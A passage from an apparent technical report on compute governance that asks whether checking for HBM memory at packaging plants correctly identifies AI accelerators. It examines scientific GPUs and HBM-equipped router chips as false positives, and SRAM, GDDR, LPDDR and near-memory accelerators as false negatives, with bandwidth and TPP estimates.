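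But the same threshold excludes the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay just under the US limits on computing speed. The H20 has 96 GB of HBM3 and is certainly an AI accelerator. Its TPP lies within the range for the Xeon Max, so a threshold low enough to include the H20 might also include the Xeon Max. The TPP check therefore removes false positives but creates a false negative. That error is important because memory bandwidth matters more than computing speed when a chip generates text.

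Memory bandwidth separates these two chips much better. The A64FX, the Xeon Max and the FPGAs all have around 1 TB/s or less, while every GPU in the table has at least 2 TB/s. A cutoff at 1.5 TB/s would sort this list correctly, though it wouldn't settle how to classify the scientific GPUs. Bandwidth also has a practical advantage over TPP, because an inspector at the packaging plant can estimate it from the number and generation of the stacks. AMD's custom EPYC is an exception, since Rastegari and colleagues' measurement works out at 1.65 TB/s per processor and the stacks can probably supply much more. An inspector would have to learn that the chip's dies are CPUs to exclude it.

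### GPUs for science

AMD's MI250X and Intel's GPU Max are the two chips that remain after both checks. The MI250X is the main processor of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and the GPU Max does most of the computation in Aurora. The laboratories that run these supercomputers bought the chips for science. Yet the MI250X has a higher TPP than the A100, which companies bought in great numbers to train AI models, and the GPU Max's TPP is within 15 percent of the H100's.

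The designers of these processors meant them for both scientific computing and AI. Intel describes each core of the GPU Max as having eight vector engines for graphics and scientific computing and eight matrix engines for AI. In one clock cycle, a core can perform 256 operations on 64-bit numbers, the format most simulations use, or 8,192 on 8-bit integers, which are useful for running AI models but almost useless for simulating fluids. Intel also promoted Aurora as the fastest supercomputer for AI.

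Whether such a chip is a false positive therefore depends on what software its owner runs, which can change. A count of the AI computing a country could use should include these GPUs. Aurora's alone have the TPP of about 54,000 H100s. Inspecting the packaging plant would not show how much computing AI developers are using today. For that, an inspector would need the laboratory's records of what its machine has been running.

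## Router chips that carry HBM

A router connects several network links and forwards each packet, a small block of data with a destination address, to the link it should leave by. Chips for the fastest routers carry HBM, mainly to hold packets while an outgoing link is busy. These chips don't run AI models, so they are false positives. Many are now used for AI, though, because companies have begun to spread AI clusters across distant data centers, and the links between sites need routers with a lot of memory.

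### Why a router needs a packet buffer

Suppose packets arrive at full speed on two 800 Gb/s links, and all of them have to leave on a third link of the same speed. The third link can carry only half of them as they arrive, so the router stores the rest in a packet buffer, which fills at 800 Gb/s, or 100 GB/s, until the senders slow down. If the buffer fills up first, the router has to discard packets.

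The right size for the buffer depends on how quickly the senders react. Most internet traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which the receiver acknowledges the data it gets and the sender limits how much unacknowledged data it has under way. The sender raises this limit until a packet goes missing, then halves it. It learns of the loss only after about one round-trip time (RTT), the time a packet and its acknowledgment take to travel there and back. Just before the loss, the data under way consist of RTT × C on the links, where C is the link's capacity, plus a full buffer, B. To keep the link busy, half of that total must still be enough to fill it:

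(RTT × C + B) ÷ 2 ≥ RTT × C, so B ≥ RTT × C.

APNIC's *Sizing router buffers* (2023), an article by an engineer at the router maker Juniper, gives typical values for the RTT. It is 30 to 50 microseconds inside a data center, at least 40 milliseconds between New York and San Francisco, and 200 to 300 milliseconds between continents. A chip with 14.4 terabits per second (Tb/s) of links and an RTT of 100 milliseconds would need

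14.4 Tb/s × 0.1 s ÷ 8 = 180 GB.

(The article prints 144 GB, apparently a slip in converting bits to bytes.)

On-chip memory is far too small for this. According to the same article, 256 MB of it takes up 15 to 20 percent of the largest die that a 3-nanometer process can make. At 7.2 Tb/s, 256 MB fills in 284 microseconds, which is several times longer than a round trip inside a data center but less than 1 percent of a trip across the United States. On-chip memory is therefore enough for switches inside data centers, and HBM is mostly for chips that serve longer links.

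Engineers have argued for two decades about whether routers need so much buffer memory. Stanford researchers showed in 2004 that when many TCP connections share a link and slow down at different times, their fluctuations partly cancel out. With N long-lived connections, the requirement falls to RTT × C ÷ √N, so 10,000 connections would reduce the 180 GB to 1.8 GB. Operators have been slow to rely on this because N changes with the traffic and some applications can't tolerate the brief losses that the formula allows. Even 1.8 GB is seven times the 256 MB of on-chip memory, and the buffer would fit on the chip only with about half a million connections. A fast chip on long links therefore needs external memory under either formula.

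### How a packet moves through a hybrid buffer

Older routers wrote every packet to external memory and read it back when the outgoing link was free. Cisco's *Converged Web Scale Switching and Routing Becomes a Reality* (2020) explains that this stopped working because the bandwidth of network chips grew faster than that of memory. By the mid-2010s, manufacturers were making fast switches with small buffers and slower routers with large ones.

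HBM narrowed the gap but did not close it. A 14.4 Tb/s chip that stored every packet in HBM would need 28.8 Tb/s of memory bandwidth, because it would have to write and read each packet. Supplying that would take at least five HBM3 stacks running at their peak. A router chip has little room for that many because the circuits for the network links already occupy most of the die's edges.

Cisco's answer is to send only the congested traffic to HBM:

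1. A packet arrives and goes into on-chip memory. The chip looks up its address and assigns it to a queue for one outgoing link.
2. If the link is free, the chip sends the packet straight from on-chip memory. The packet never enters the HBM.
3. If packets for that link arrive faster than they can leave, the queue grows and the chip moves it to HBM. Queues for other links stay where they are.
4. As the link frees up, the chip reads packets back from HBM into a small on-chip buffer slightly ahead of time, because HBM takes longer to respond. It then sends them in their original order.
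5. When the congestion has passed, new packets for that link stay on the chip again.

Cisco doesn't publish its exact rule for moving a queue. In the designs that APNIC describes, each queue has a length threshold that the operator can set. The scheme relies on only a few queues being congested at any time. If many overflow together, the connection to the HBM becomes a bottleneck and the chip drops packets.

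*Squeezing Every Last Watt from Juniper Express Silicon* gives the usable bandwidth of an HBM2E stack as about 2.6 Tb/s (Yeluri, a Juniper engineer). Since each stored packet crosses the interface twice, one stack can buffer about 1.3 Tb/s of traffic. Juniper's largest Express 5 chip handles 28.8 Tb/s and has four stacks, so at most about 18 percent of its traffic can pass through HBM at once.

### How much traffic the chips can hold

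Cisco's Q200 handles 12.8 Tb/s and has 8 GB of HBM. At full rate, the HBM holds

8 GB × 8 ÷ 12.8 Tb/s = 5 milliseconds of traffic.

The 8 GB buffer can hold 5 milliseconds of the chip's full traffic, which is less than a 40-millisecond round trip. But the congested links can share the whole buffer, so if they carry a tenth of the chip's traffic, it can hold 50 milliseconds of their traffic.

Juniper's newer Express 5 chip has 32 GB of HBM in four 8 GB units, according to *Introducing PTX10002-36QDD* (Fevrier, 2024). At 28.8 terabits per second, that is enough to buffer at most 8.9 milliseconds of traffic (32 × 8 ÷ 28.8), because Juniper also uses the HBM for other data.

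| Chip | Traffic in each direction | HBM generation | Stacks | HBM capacity | Traffic held at full rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom Jericho2 | 4.8 Tb/s | HBM2 | 2 | 8 GB | 13 ms |
| Broadcom Jericho4 | about 25.6 Tb/s | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | unknown |
| Cisco Q200 | 12.8 Tb/s | not stated | not stated | 8 GB | 5 ms |
| Cisco P200 | 51.2 Tb/s | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | unknown |
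| Juniper Trio 6 | 1.6 Tb/s | HBM2 | not stated | 8 GB, half of it for packets | 20 ms |
| Juniper Express 5 | 28.8 Tb/s | HBM2E | 4 | 32 GB | up to 8.9 ms |

The figures for Jericho2 come from Broadcom's data sheet, *Integrated Packet Processor Traffic Manager and Fabric Interface Single Chip Device* (2023), which also lists 32 MB of on-chip buffer. The HBM is 250 times as large. *Trio 6 Packet Walkthrough* (Roy and Fevrier, 2024) describes Trio 6, the chip in Juniper's more versatile but slower routers. It lists 64 MB of on-chip packet memory, enough to hold 320 microseconds of traffic.

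Manufacturers have disclosed less about the memory in their newest chips. Broadcom's announcement of the Jericho2c+, as reproduced by NikKTech, mentions an HBM buffer but not its capacity. In *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4*, The Next Platform could not establish the capacity of the Jericho3-AI or the Jericho4, only that the Jericho4's HBM has twice the bandwidth of its predecessor's. Cisco's P200 data sheet (2025) lists a large external packet buffer inside the package but does not name the type of memory. It is almost certainly HBM, which Cisco used in the Q200. Finding out how many stacks these chips use would require examining a package or asking the manufacturer.

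### One design with and without HBM

Juniper, which now belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), builds the Express 5 family from two dies. One forwards packets, and the other connects chips within a large router. *Juniper's Express 5* (Wu, 2022), a Hot Chips conference presentation, describes several packages that use these dies. One 28.8 Tb/s version has two forwarding dies, each on its own silicon interposer with HBM2E. Another version has one die of each kind, also with HBM2E. Two more versions use the forwarding die without HBM, one for 14.4 Tb/s and one for 28.8 Tb/s.

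The first products, which Juniper announced in 2024, did not include those two. They did include the connecting die, both in a package with a forwarding die and HBM and alone in a package without HBM. An inspector at the plant that makes the connecting dies therefore couldn't tell which of them would be packaged with HBM. If Juniper sells the versions without HBM, two packages with the same forwarding die could also differ in whether they have the marker.

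Express 5 uses HBM to store packets and the full forwarding table, which lists which way to send traffic for each range of addresses. Juniper gives the table's capacity as 10 million entries of 40 bytes each, or 400 MB, and compression raises the number of entries to 16 million. The full table is too big for the forwarding die, which has 3 billion bits of on-chip memory, or 375 MB, for all its functions. The chip keeps up to a million recently used routes in an on-chip cache.

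This works because a few routes carry most of the traffic. In a study of the American network operator Comcast that Juniper cites, 0.5 percent of the 575,000 routes carried 90 percent of the traffic and another 4 percent carried 9 percent. A cache of about 26,000 routes could have handled 99 percent of that traffic. When a route isn't in the cache, the chip fetches it from HBM and keeps a copy. Express 5 can also store up to 8 million traffic counters in HBM, and Trio 6 reserves 4 GB for its tables. These chips would therefore still have uses for HBM if their packet buffers were smaller.

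### Routers between AI data centers

Router vendors expect AI to increase demand for deep buffers, which are large enough to need external memory. Cisco argues that electricity now limits the size of an AI cluster at one site, so operators have to divide the work among several. Broadcom makes a similar case for the Jericho4. According to DIGITIMES, the company sees a need to join data centers of 50 to 60 megawatts, more than 100 kilometers apart, into single clusters. The Next Platform describes one configuration with a million accelerators, 250,000 at each site. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switches connect the machines within a site, and Jericho4 connects the sites.

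By the simple buffer formula, a router needs more memory as the distance grows. Light in a fiber takes about 1 millisecond to cover 100 kilometers and return, so a P200 sending 51.2 Tb/s over that distance would need a 6.4 GB buffer. At that rate, 256 MB of on-chip memory would fill in 40 microseconds. At 1,000 kilometers, the P200 would need 64 GB.

Lost packets can also slow training, because accelerators exchange results at each step and many may have to wait while one sender resends a lost packet. Cisco says that even minor losses can seriously disrupt AI jobs, and that buffers must absorb sudden shifts in traffic when a link fails. Cisco has an interest in saying so, but it was already shipping P200 routers to its first hyperscale customers, the largest cloud companies, when it launched them in October 2025. HPE (2026) followed in February with the PTX12000, a line of large Express 5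 routers for AI traffic between data centers.

Fevrier (2026), in *Introducing PTX12000 Chassis*, describes routers with 8 or 12 line cards, each carrying three Express 5 packages. The larger model therefore has 36 packages with HBM. Each package has one forwarding die, so it probably has two HBM stacks, half as many as the version with two forwarding dies. The larger router would then have 72 stacks, about as many as fourteen H100s.

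Cisco reaches the same total of 518.4 Tb/s in an 18-slot router with one P200 per card, according to a Cisco product summary. One router can therefore have twice as many packages with HBM as another of the same capacity. The number also falls as chips improve. Cisco says its 51.2 Tb/s router uses a single P200, while its 2023 model of similar capacity needed 92 chips, though not all of those would have had HBM.

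Routers remain a small addition even in a cluster that uses them everywhere. Juniper proposes a network for 9,216 ports of 400 Gb/s, built from eight routers with 32 Express 5 chips each. Suppose every port serves one H100 and every router chip has two stacks:

| | Packages with HBM | Stacks |
|---|---|---|
| H100 accelerators | 9,216 | 46,080 |
| Express 5 router chips | 256 | 512 |
| Router chips' share | 2.7% | 1.1% |

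An inspector who mistook all the router chips for accelerators would overcount by less than 3 percent. The error would be larger at a packaging plant that mainly serves network companies.

Limited HBM supply may slow the growth of this group. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) warns that AI's demand for HBM is also tightening supply for makers of network equipment. Express 5 has another problem because it uses HBM2E, which memory makers were already phasing out when AMD discontinued its FPGAs with that memory.

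### Telling a router chip from an accelerator

A chip's name and customer are poor guides to whether it is an AI accelerator. Broadcom's Jericho line began in the telecom boom around 2000. Byrne's *Broadcom Retargets Jericho at AI Clusters* describes how the company adapted it for AI by doubling the speed of its links and removing features that large training systems don't need. The resulting chip, Jericho3-AI, goes into AI clusters but does none of the computation. Cisco's data sheet for the P200 lists a "Neural Processing Unit", a common term for an AI processor, so a keyword search of data sheets would flag the chip. But the unit handles packets, and the phrase looks like a wrong expansion of NPU, which in networking stands for network processing unit.

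The Express 5 package, like that of the A64FX, could also be mistaken for an accelerator's. Express 5 has 7-nanometer dies from TSMC, silicon interposers and four HBM stacks, and Juniper gives CoWoS as an example of the packaging such chips require.

Counting HBM stacks distinguishes some router chips from accelerators, but not all. Jericho2's two HBM2 stacks supply about 0.5 TB/s, well below the bandwidth of any recent data-center GPU. Express 5's four HBM2E stacks would supply between 1.6 and 1.8 TB/s at normal HBM2E speeds, not far below the A100's 2.0 TB/s. That is above the 1.5 TB/s cutoff that separates the A64FX and Xeon Max from GPUs, so an inspector who relied on memory bandwidth alone would classify Express 5 as an accelerator.

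Comparing HBM bandwidth with network bandwidth is a better way to tell routers from accelerators. Express 5 can send 28.8 Tb/s out of the package, about twice the peak bandwidth of its HBM. An H100's HBM supplies 26.8 Tb/s, roughly seven times what its links to other chips can send. The ratios differ because a router forwards most packets without storing them in HBM, while an accelerator repeatedly reads the same weights from HBM and sends out comparatively little.

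The network links are easy to recognize in a finished router. The 28.8 Tb/s Express 5 has 288 network lanes, and the router built around it has 36 sockets for optical modules on the front. At the packaging plant, an inspector would need to compare the package with a list of what each contact does. Broadcom includes such a list in its public data sheet for Jericho2.

Arithmetic performance is the most direct way to tell a router chip from an AI accelerator. A router chip has circuits that read addresses, search tables and manage queues, and it doesn't need matrix units. Cisco rates the P200 in packets and table lookups per second. Trio 6 is closer to a general processor, with 160 small programmable engines running at 1.2 GHz. If each engine completed one 32-bit operation per clock cycle, the chip's TPP would be about 6, compared with 15,820 for the H100. Even a very low TPP threshold would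 exclude Trio 6, though TPP isn't visible on the package.

### Proposals for routers with many stacks

Researchers have proposed router packages with far more HBM than any current accelerator. *Scaling Routers with In-Package Optics and High-Bandwidth Memories* (Keslassy, Yavlovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-package router with 16 separate switches, each with four HBM4 stacks. The 64 stacks could hold about 4 TB. Optical fibers running directly into the package would carry 655 Tb/s in each direction, nearly 13 times the capacity of a P200. At that rate the HBM would hold 50 milliseconds of traffic, ten times as much as in the Q200.

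Every packet in the proposed switch would pass through HBM, just as every packet passed through memory in the oldest routers. HBM reaches its full speed only when it reads or writes large blocks, and packets are small. Opening and closing a section of the memory takes about 30 nanoseconds. If the chip handled packets one at a time, this delay would reduce throughput by a factor of 2.6 for 1,500-byte packets and by a factor of 39 for the smallest ones. The switch would instead collect packets bound for the same output into 512 KB blocks and write each block across all 128 channels of its four stacks at once.

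Nobody has built this router. Keslassy and colleagues tested how evenly the design would spread its load, using data from real backbone networks and artificial traffic between AI data centers. They found little loss compared with more complex methods, and they expect power consumption to be the main obstacle. *Petabit Router-in-a-Package*, an earlier paper on the design by Keslassy and Lin (2025), notes that manufacturers could divide it into 16 smaller packages.

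Such a router would defeat two of the simpler checks. It would have 64 HBM stacks, as many as eight accelerators with eight stacks each, and its memory bandwidth would be twice its outgoing traffic because it writes every packet to HBM and reads it back. An inspector could still recognize it by the thousand or so optical fibers running into the package and by its lack of matrix units.

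## AI accelerators built without HBM

Some AI accelerators have no HBM, so an inspector who looks for HBM to identify accelerators would miss them. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that all leading accelerators for training and running generative AI used HBM. A year later, Nvidia had an AI chip without HBM in full production, and OpenAI was using another such chip to serve customers who pay for speed.

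These chips replace HBM with SRAM on the processor die, ordinary DRAM on the circuit board, or DRAM that has computing circuits next to it. The table shows how many of each chip it would take to hold the 70 GB model from the earlier example.

| Product | Memory | Capacity | Needed for 70 GB | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | SRAM | 0.5 GB | 140 | Full production since August 2026 |
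| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM | 44 GB | 2 | On sale |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 server card | GDDR7 | 96 GB | 1 | On sale |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX, first design | GDDR7 | 128 GB | 1 | Dropped; HBM4 version planned for 2027 |
| Tenstorrent Blackhole card | GDDR6 | 32 GB | 3 | On sale |
| Intel Crescent Island | LPDDR5X | 160 GB | 1 | Announced in 2025, with samples planned for late 2026 |
| Qualcomm AI200 card | LPDDR | 768 GB | 1 | Announced in 2025 for 2026 |
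| Qualcomm high-bandwidth compute | Near-memory DRAM | not stated | unknown | No shipping date given |

### Models held in SRAM

SRAM is the memory that processors use for their caches. A bit of SRAM usually takes six transistors, while a bit of DRAM takes one transistor and a capacitor, so SRAM needs much more silicon and costs much more per gigabyte. But designers can spread SRAM among the arithmetic units, and the chip can read many parts of it at once without sending data off the die.

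Groq, an American startup, built its LPU (language processing unit) on this principle. Nvidia licensed the technology for $20 billion in December 2025 and hired Groq's founder and other key staff, according to 财联社's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026). The resulting Groq 3 LPU has 500 MB of SRAM with 150 TB/s of bandwidth. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* reports that Nvidia's current GPU, Rubin, has 288 GB of HBM4 with 22 TB/s. The LPU therefore has almost seven times Rubin's bandwidth but less than 0.2 percent of its memory capacity.

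The weights of a 70 GB model would fill

70 GB ÷ 0.5 GB = 140 LPUs,

while a single H100 could hold them. Nvidia sells the chips in LPX racks of 256, which have 128 GB of SRAM in total, so the model takes up more than half a rack.

The 140 chips generate text much faster than the H100. In a simple arrangement, each chip holds a slice of the model's layers, and the chips process each token in turn. Each chip reads its 500 MB in 3.3 microseconds, so a token passes through all 140 in about 0.47 milliseconds. That would allow about 2,100 tokens a second for one user, compared with at most 48 on the H100. Communication between the chips adds time, while splitting individual layers across several chips saves some.

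This many chips can work together because Groq's compiler, the software that prepares the model to run, sets in advance when each chip reads its memory, computes and sends its result, so no chip has to wait unpredictably for data. Nvidia cites a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis in which an LPX rack produced 3,400 tokens a second. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that this was four times the rate of the nearest public competitor, apparently a Cerebras system.

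Long conversations are a problem for LPUs because of the key-value cache. In the *FlashAccel* example, the cache for one conversation would fill four LPUs at 8,000 tokens and 32 at 64,000. Nvidia therefore divides the work between LPUs and GPUs:

1. Rubin GPUs read the prompt and build the key-value cache in their HBM.
2. For each new token, the GPUs carry out attention, the part of the model that consults the cache.
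3. The GPUs send the intermediate results to the LPUs, which run the feed-forward layers. These use only the model's fixed weights.
4. The LPUs send their results back, and the two kinds of chip repeat the exchange until the token is complete.

In another arrangement, the LPUs run a small model that drafts several tokens ahead, and the GPUs check the drafts with the large model.

LPX racks will therefore usually stand near GPUs that carry HBM. An inspector looking for HBM would find the data center but underestimate its computing capacity. Operators also have a reason to keep most of their GPUs. According to ServeTheHome, adding LPUs raises speed per user by up to five times at the fast end, but GPUs remain more efficient when only total output matters. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) likewise judges that Groq's small memory made large installations without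 GPUs impractical for most customers, because such installations produced too few tokens per watt.

Nvidia announced full production of the Groq 3 LPX on August 24, 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia Groq 3 LPX enters full production for faster agentic AI inference*). The cloud company Nebius expected to bring its first LPX racks online later that year. Samsung makes the LPUs, while TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs, so inspectors stationed only at TSMC would not see any LPUs. TrendForce (2026) reports that Nvidia plans a faster successor, the LP40, for its next generation of systems.

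Cerebras, an American company that went public in May 2026, avoids most of the communication between chips by making one enormous chip. A plant normally cuts a wafer into separate dies, but Cerebras keeps 84 of them joined and runs wiring across the gaps. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) describes the current product, the WSE-3, which covers 46,225 square millimeters, has 44 GB of SRAM on about half that area, and supplies 21,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Defects are inevitable on so much silicon, so Cerebras builds 970,000 small cores, enables 900,000 and routes data around the bad ones.

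The wafer's 44 GB is a huge amount of SRAM but only slightly more than one 36 GB stack of HBM3E. A GPU with eight such stacks has 6.5 times as much memory as the wafer. The wafer's external links are also slow, at 150 GB/s in total. This matters little when two wafers share the 70 GB model, because only intermediate results cross between them. For a model of this size, these are typically 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, or about 16 KB.

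Each wafer draws about 25 kilowatts and needs custom power delivery and cooling. Cerebras packages the wafers itself, so an inspector at an ordinary packaging plant would never see one. But at the wafer plant, the WSE-3 would be easier to recognize than any chip with HBM, because the wafer isn't cut into separate chips.

Cerebras has a contract worth more than $20 billion to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing. At 25 kilowatts per wafer, that is enough power for 30,000 wafers, though the real number would be lower because cooling and other equipment also need power. Thirty thousand wafers would be about 1.4 percent of TSMC's 2025 output from its 5-nanometer processes, by Epoch AI's estimate. Cerebras also has a partnership with Amazon's cloud business, and *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports a deal with Microsoft.

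### GDDR and LPDDR on the circuit board

GDDR and LPDDR have lower bandwidth than HBM, so they suit work that uses each weight many times after loading it from memory. The main example is prefill, the first stage of inference, in which the model processes the user's prompt.

Suppose an H100 receives a prompt of 10,000 tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. Multiplying by the weights takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1,400 trillion in all, which take the chip 0.7 seconds. It can use each weight for all 10,000 tokens, so in principle it has to read the 70 GB of weights only once, which takes 0.02 seconds. If the chip had GDDR7 at 1.8 TB/s, the bandwidth of an RTX 5090, instead of HBM, reading the weights would take 0.04 seconds. The chip can read weights and do arithmetic at the same time, so the prompt would still take 0.7 seconds. When the model started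 to answer, however, the maximum speed for one user would be 26 tokens a second instead of 48.

Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a chip designed for prefill, in September 2025, with 128 GB of GDDR7 and up to 30,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) called it a game changer because operators could now buy separate hardware for prefill and decode (generation). The chip would have been a serious false negative for a test based on HBM. *Rubin CPX* assumes that Nvidia doubled the nominal speed by counting operations skipped because they involve zeros. Even then, the chip's TPP would be 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, nearly four times the H100's.

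The GDDR7 version of Nvidia's Rubin CPX never reached the market. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported in March that the CPX had disappeared from Nvidia's presentations and that Groq's LPUs seemed to have replaced it. PC Gamer's *It looks like Nvidia's AI inference GPU won't see the light* cited a Korean report that suppliers had seen no orders for the circuit boards or memory the CPX would need.

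Nvidia has since revived the project with HBM. 李 reports in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目* that, according to the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, Nvidia now plans a CPX with 168 GB of HBM4, with production to start in the first quarter of 2027. Kuo says reading prompts and building caches makes up more than half of all inference work, and that Nvidia recommends one CPX for every Rubin GPU. If he is right, the chip that would have been the most powerful GDDR accelerator will have HBM, and the marker will correctly identify it as an AI accelerator.

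Other accelerators on sale also use GDDR. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has 96 GB of GDDR7 at about 1.6 TB/s. It can hold the 70 GB model and generate up to 23 tokens a second for one user, about half as many as an H100. The Blackhole card from the Canadian company Tenstorrent has 32 GB of GDDR6 at about 0.5 TB/s, and Tenstorrent relies on network links to combine many cards.

LPDDR is slower still, but it offers a lot of capacity for little power. A designer can raise the bandwidth by connecting more packages, but matching an H100 would take 49 packages of LPDDR5X at 68 GB/s each. In October 2025, Intel and Qualcomm announced inference accelerators that use LPDDR. One Qualcomm AI200 card can hold ten copies of the 70 GB model, or one copy and almost 700 GB of key-value caches. Such cards suit operators who want to serve large models cheaply and can accept slower answers.

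Accelerators with GDDR memory are the hardest of these false negatives to spot. As PC Gamer notes, the memory sits on the circuit board instead of in the processor's package, so an inspector at the packaging plant would see a processor with no memory. The RTX PRO 6000 also uses the same processor die as the RTX 5090 gaming card. A TPP threshold of 4,800 would catch the accelerator but also flag the gaming card as a false positive. An inspector would have to follow the dies to the card assembly plants to see which ones become server products.

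### DRAM with computing circuits beside it

Near-memory computing keeps the model in DRAM but does part of the arithmetic next to the DRAM, so most of the data never has to travel to a separate processor. Qualcomm calls its version high-bandwidth compute (HBC).

A layer with 8,192 inputs and 28,672 outputs has 235 million weights. An ordinary accelerator moves all of them, 235 MB at 1 byte per weight, from HBM to the processor to apply the layer to one token. If computing circuits sit beside the memory, only the inputs and outputs have to move between the memory and the processor, about 74 KB at 2 bytes per number. In the ideal case, this cuts traffic by a factor of about 3,000. The reduction is smaller for larger batches, because each user adds inputs and outputs while the weights stay the same.

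Qualcomm's *HBC vs HBM vs SRAM* claims that HBC has six times the bandwidth per watt of HBM with large batches, and 200 times the capacity per watt of SRAM. Both figures are Qualcomm's estimates against competitors' published specifications. Qualcomm concedes that SRAM is at least as good for feed-forward layers when a system serves few users and has to answer quickly. It argues that SRAM can't handle attention well because the key-value cache keeps growing. The way Nvidia divides work between GPUs and LPUs supports this.

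Whether an inspector would recognize HBC as HBM depends on the features they check. Both put logic circuits beneath DRAM, so an inspector looking for stacked DRAM might well flag HBC. But HBC needs a much narrower connection to the rest of the system, so it could work without the interposer and the thousand or more data lines beside the processor. An inspector who relied on those features, or on shipping records for standard HBM stacks, would miss it. A marker based on stacked DRAM of any kind would be more likely to catch it, though a legal definition may be narrower, as the one in the US export control is.

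Qualcomm's article gives no shipping date or sales figures. The company said in 2025 that it would release the AI250, an accelerator with near-memory computing, in 2027, after the AI200. For now, an HBM count would miss few, if any, accelerators in this group.

### Training large models without HBM

Leading developers usually train large models on accelerators with HBM, but training does not inherently require it. Like prefill, training can tolerate lower memory bandwidth, so capacity is the bigger obstacle. The training recipe described earlier needs 1,120 GB of memory for a 70-billion-parameter model, which would take 2,240 LPUs, 26 Cerebras wafers, or twelve RTX PRO 6000 cards.

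Cerebras is the strongest counterexample because customers have trained language models on its systems. The technology group G42 and the university MBZUAI, both in Abu Dhabi, accounted for about 86 percent of its 2025 revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*. Together with Cerebras, they trained Jais, an Arabic and English model that had 13 billion parameters at its release in 2023 and later 30 billion, far fewer than frontier models. Cerebras states in its *Prospectus Summary* that, by its own comparison, many customers finished training more than ten times faster than on leading GPU systems of the same generation.

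Cerebras systems use a training method called weight streaming, which Converge Digest lists among the company's core technologies. It lets them train a model without fitting all of its weights in SRAM. A separate memory unit stores the weights and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time. The wafer applies each layer to a large batch of tokens, then discards that layer's weights and receives the next. During the backward pass, the wafer sends gradients to the memory unit, which updates the weights.

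The slow link limits how well this works for large models. At 16 bits, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, and sending them once at 150 GB/s takes 0.93 seconds. In that time, a WSE-3 could perform the forward pass for about 104,000 tokens, so each wafer needs a batch of about that size to stay busy. This calculation uses Xie and colleagues' figure for the chip's real 16-bit speed, 15,600 trillion operations a second. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion, which assumes that seven out of eight operations involve a zero and can be skipped.

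Developers often train with batches of several million tokens. A batch of 4 million would occupy about 38 wafers, with the computing speed of roughly 600 H100s. More wafers would sit idle until weights arrived unless the developer used a larger batch, and beyond some point a larger batch improves training very little. The estimate is also optimistic, because each wafer must hold the intermediate results for all its tokens in 44 GB. Training without HBM is thus practical for medium-sized models, but these figures suggest that the current Cerebras design would be a poor choice for a frontier run with the computing speed of tens of thousands of H100s.

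GDDR cards have enough memory and, for most of the arithmetic, enough bandwidth, but the RTX PRO 6000 lacks NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia's data-center GPUs. Using GDDR doesn't prevent a designer from adding such links. A training chip that combined the two would be a more dangerous false negative than the LPU, which Nvidia built only for inference.

### How much computing an HBM count would miss

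Nvidia's sales provide a rough estimate of how much computing capacity has HBM. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. If every $50,000 of this paid for one Blackwell GPU and its share of the servers and network, a year of sales at that rate would come to 8.6 million GPUs, each with 192 GB of HBM, a bandwidth of 8 TB/s and a TPP of about 36,000. Their combined TPP would equal that of 19.6 million H100s. This estimate leaves out the accelerators with HBM from Google, Amazon, AMD and others, so the shares below are probably too high.

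Forecasts of LPU shipments in 2026 differ by more than a factor of ten. In March, Kuo (also spelled Guo Mingqi) expected 300 to 500 racks, or 77,000 to 128,000 chips, according to *Guo Mingqi* (2026). Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* cites later supply-chain reports of 1.5 million chips in 2026 and 2.5 million in 2027. That two-year total of 4 million is at the low end of Kuo's forecast of 4 to 5 million, so the forecasts differ mainly on how soon the chips will ship.

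Reports of Samsung's production are inconclusive. Dataconomy describes an increase from about 9,000 wafers to 15,000 as Groq's chips entered mass production, while DIGITIMES gives 15,000 as the number ordered for 2025. If the LPU is near the maximum size for a single die, a wafer holds about 60, and 15,000 wafers would yield at most 900,000 chips.

An LPX rack performs 315,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives each LPU a TPP of about 9,840, or 62 percent of an H100's. The last column shows the LPUs' share of the combined total for LPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

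| Measure | A year of Nvidia GPUs with HBM | LPUs in 2026, lowest to highest forecast | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed, in H100 equivalents | 19.6 million | 48,000 to 930,000 | 0.2% to 5% |
| Memory capacity | 1,650,000 TB | 38 to 750 TB | less than 0.1% |
| Memory bandwidth | 69 million TB/s | 12 to 225 million TB/s | 14% to 77% |

Computing speed is the best of these measures for most purposes, because it limits both training and prefill. The bandwidth figures exaggerate what LPUs can do. The WSE-3's bandwidth alone, for instance, would allow 300,000 tokens a second in the 70 GB example, but the promised speed of the "Ultrafast" service it runs for OpenAI is 750. Still, an HBM count would understate a country's capacity for very fast inference by much more than 5 percent if the higher forecast is right.

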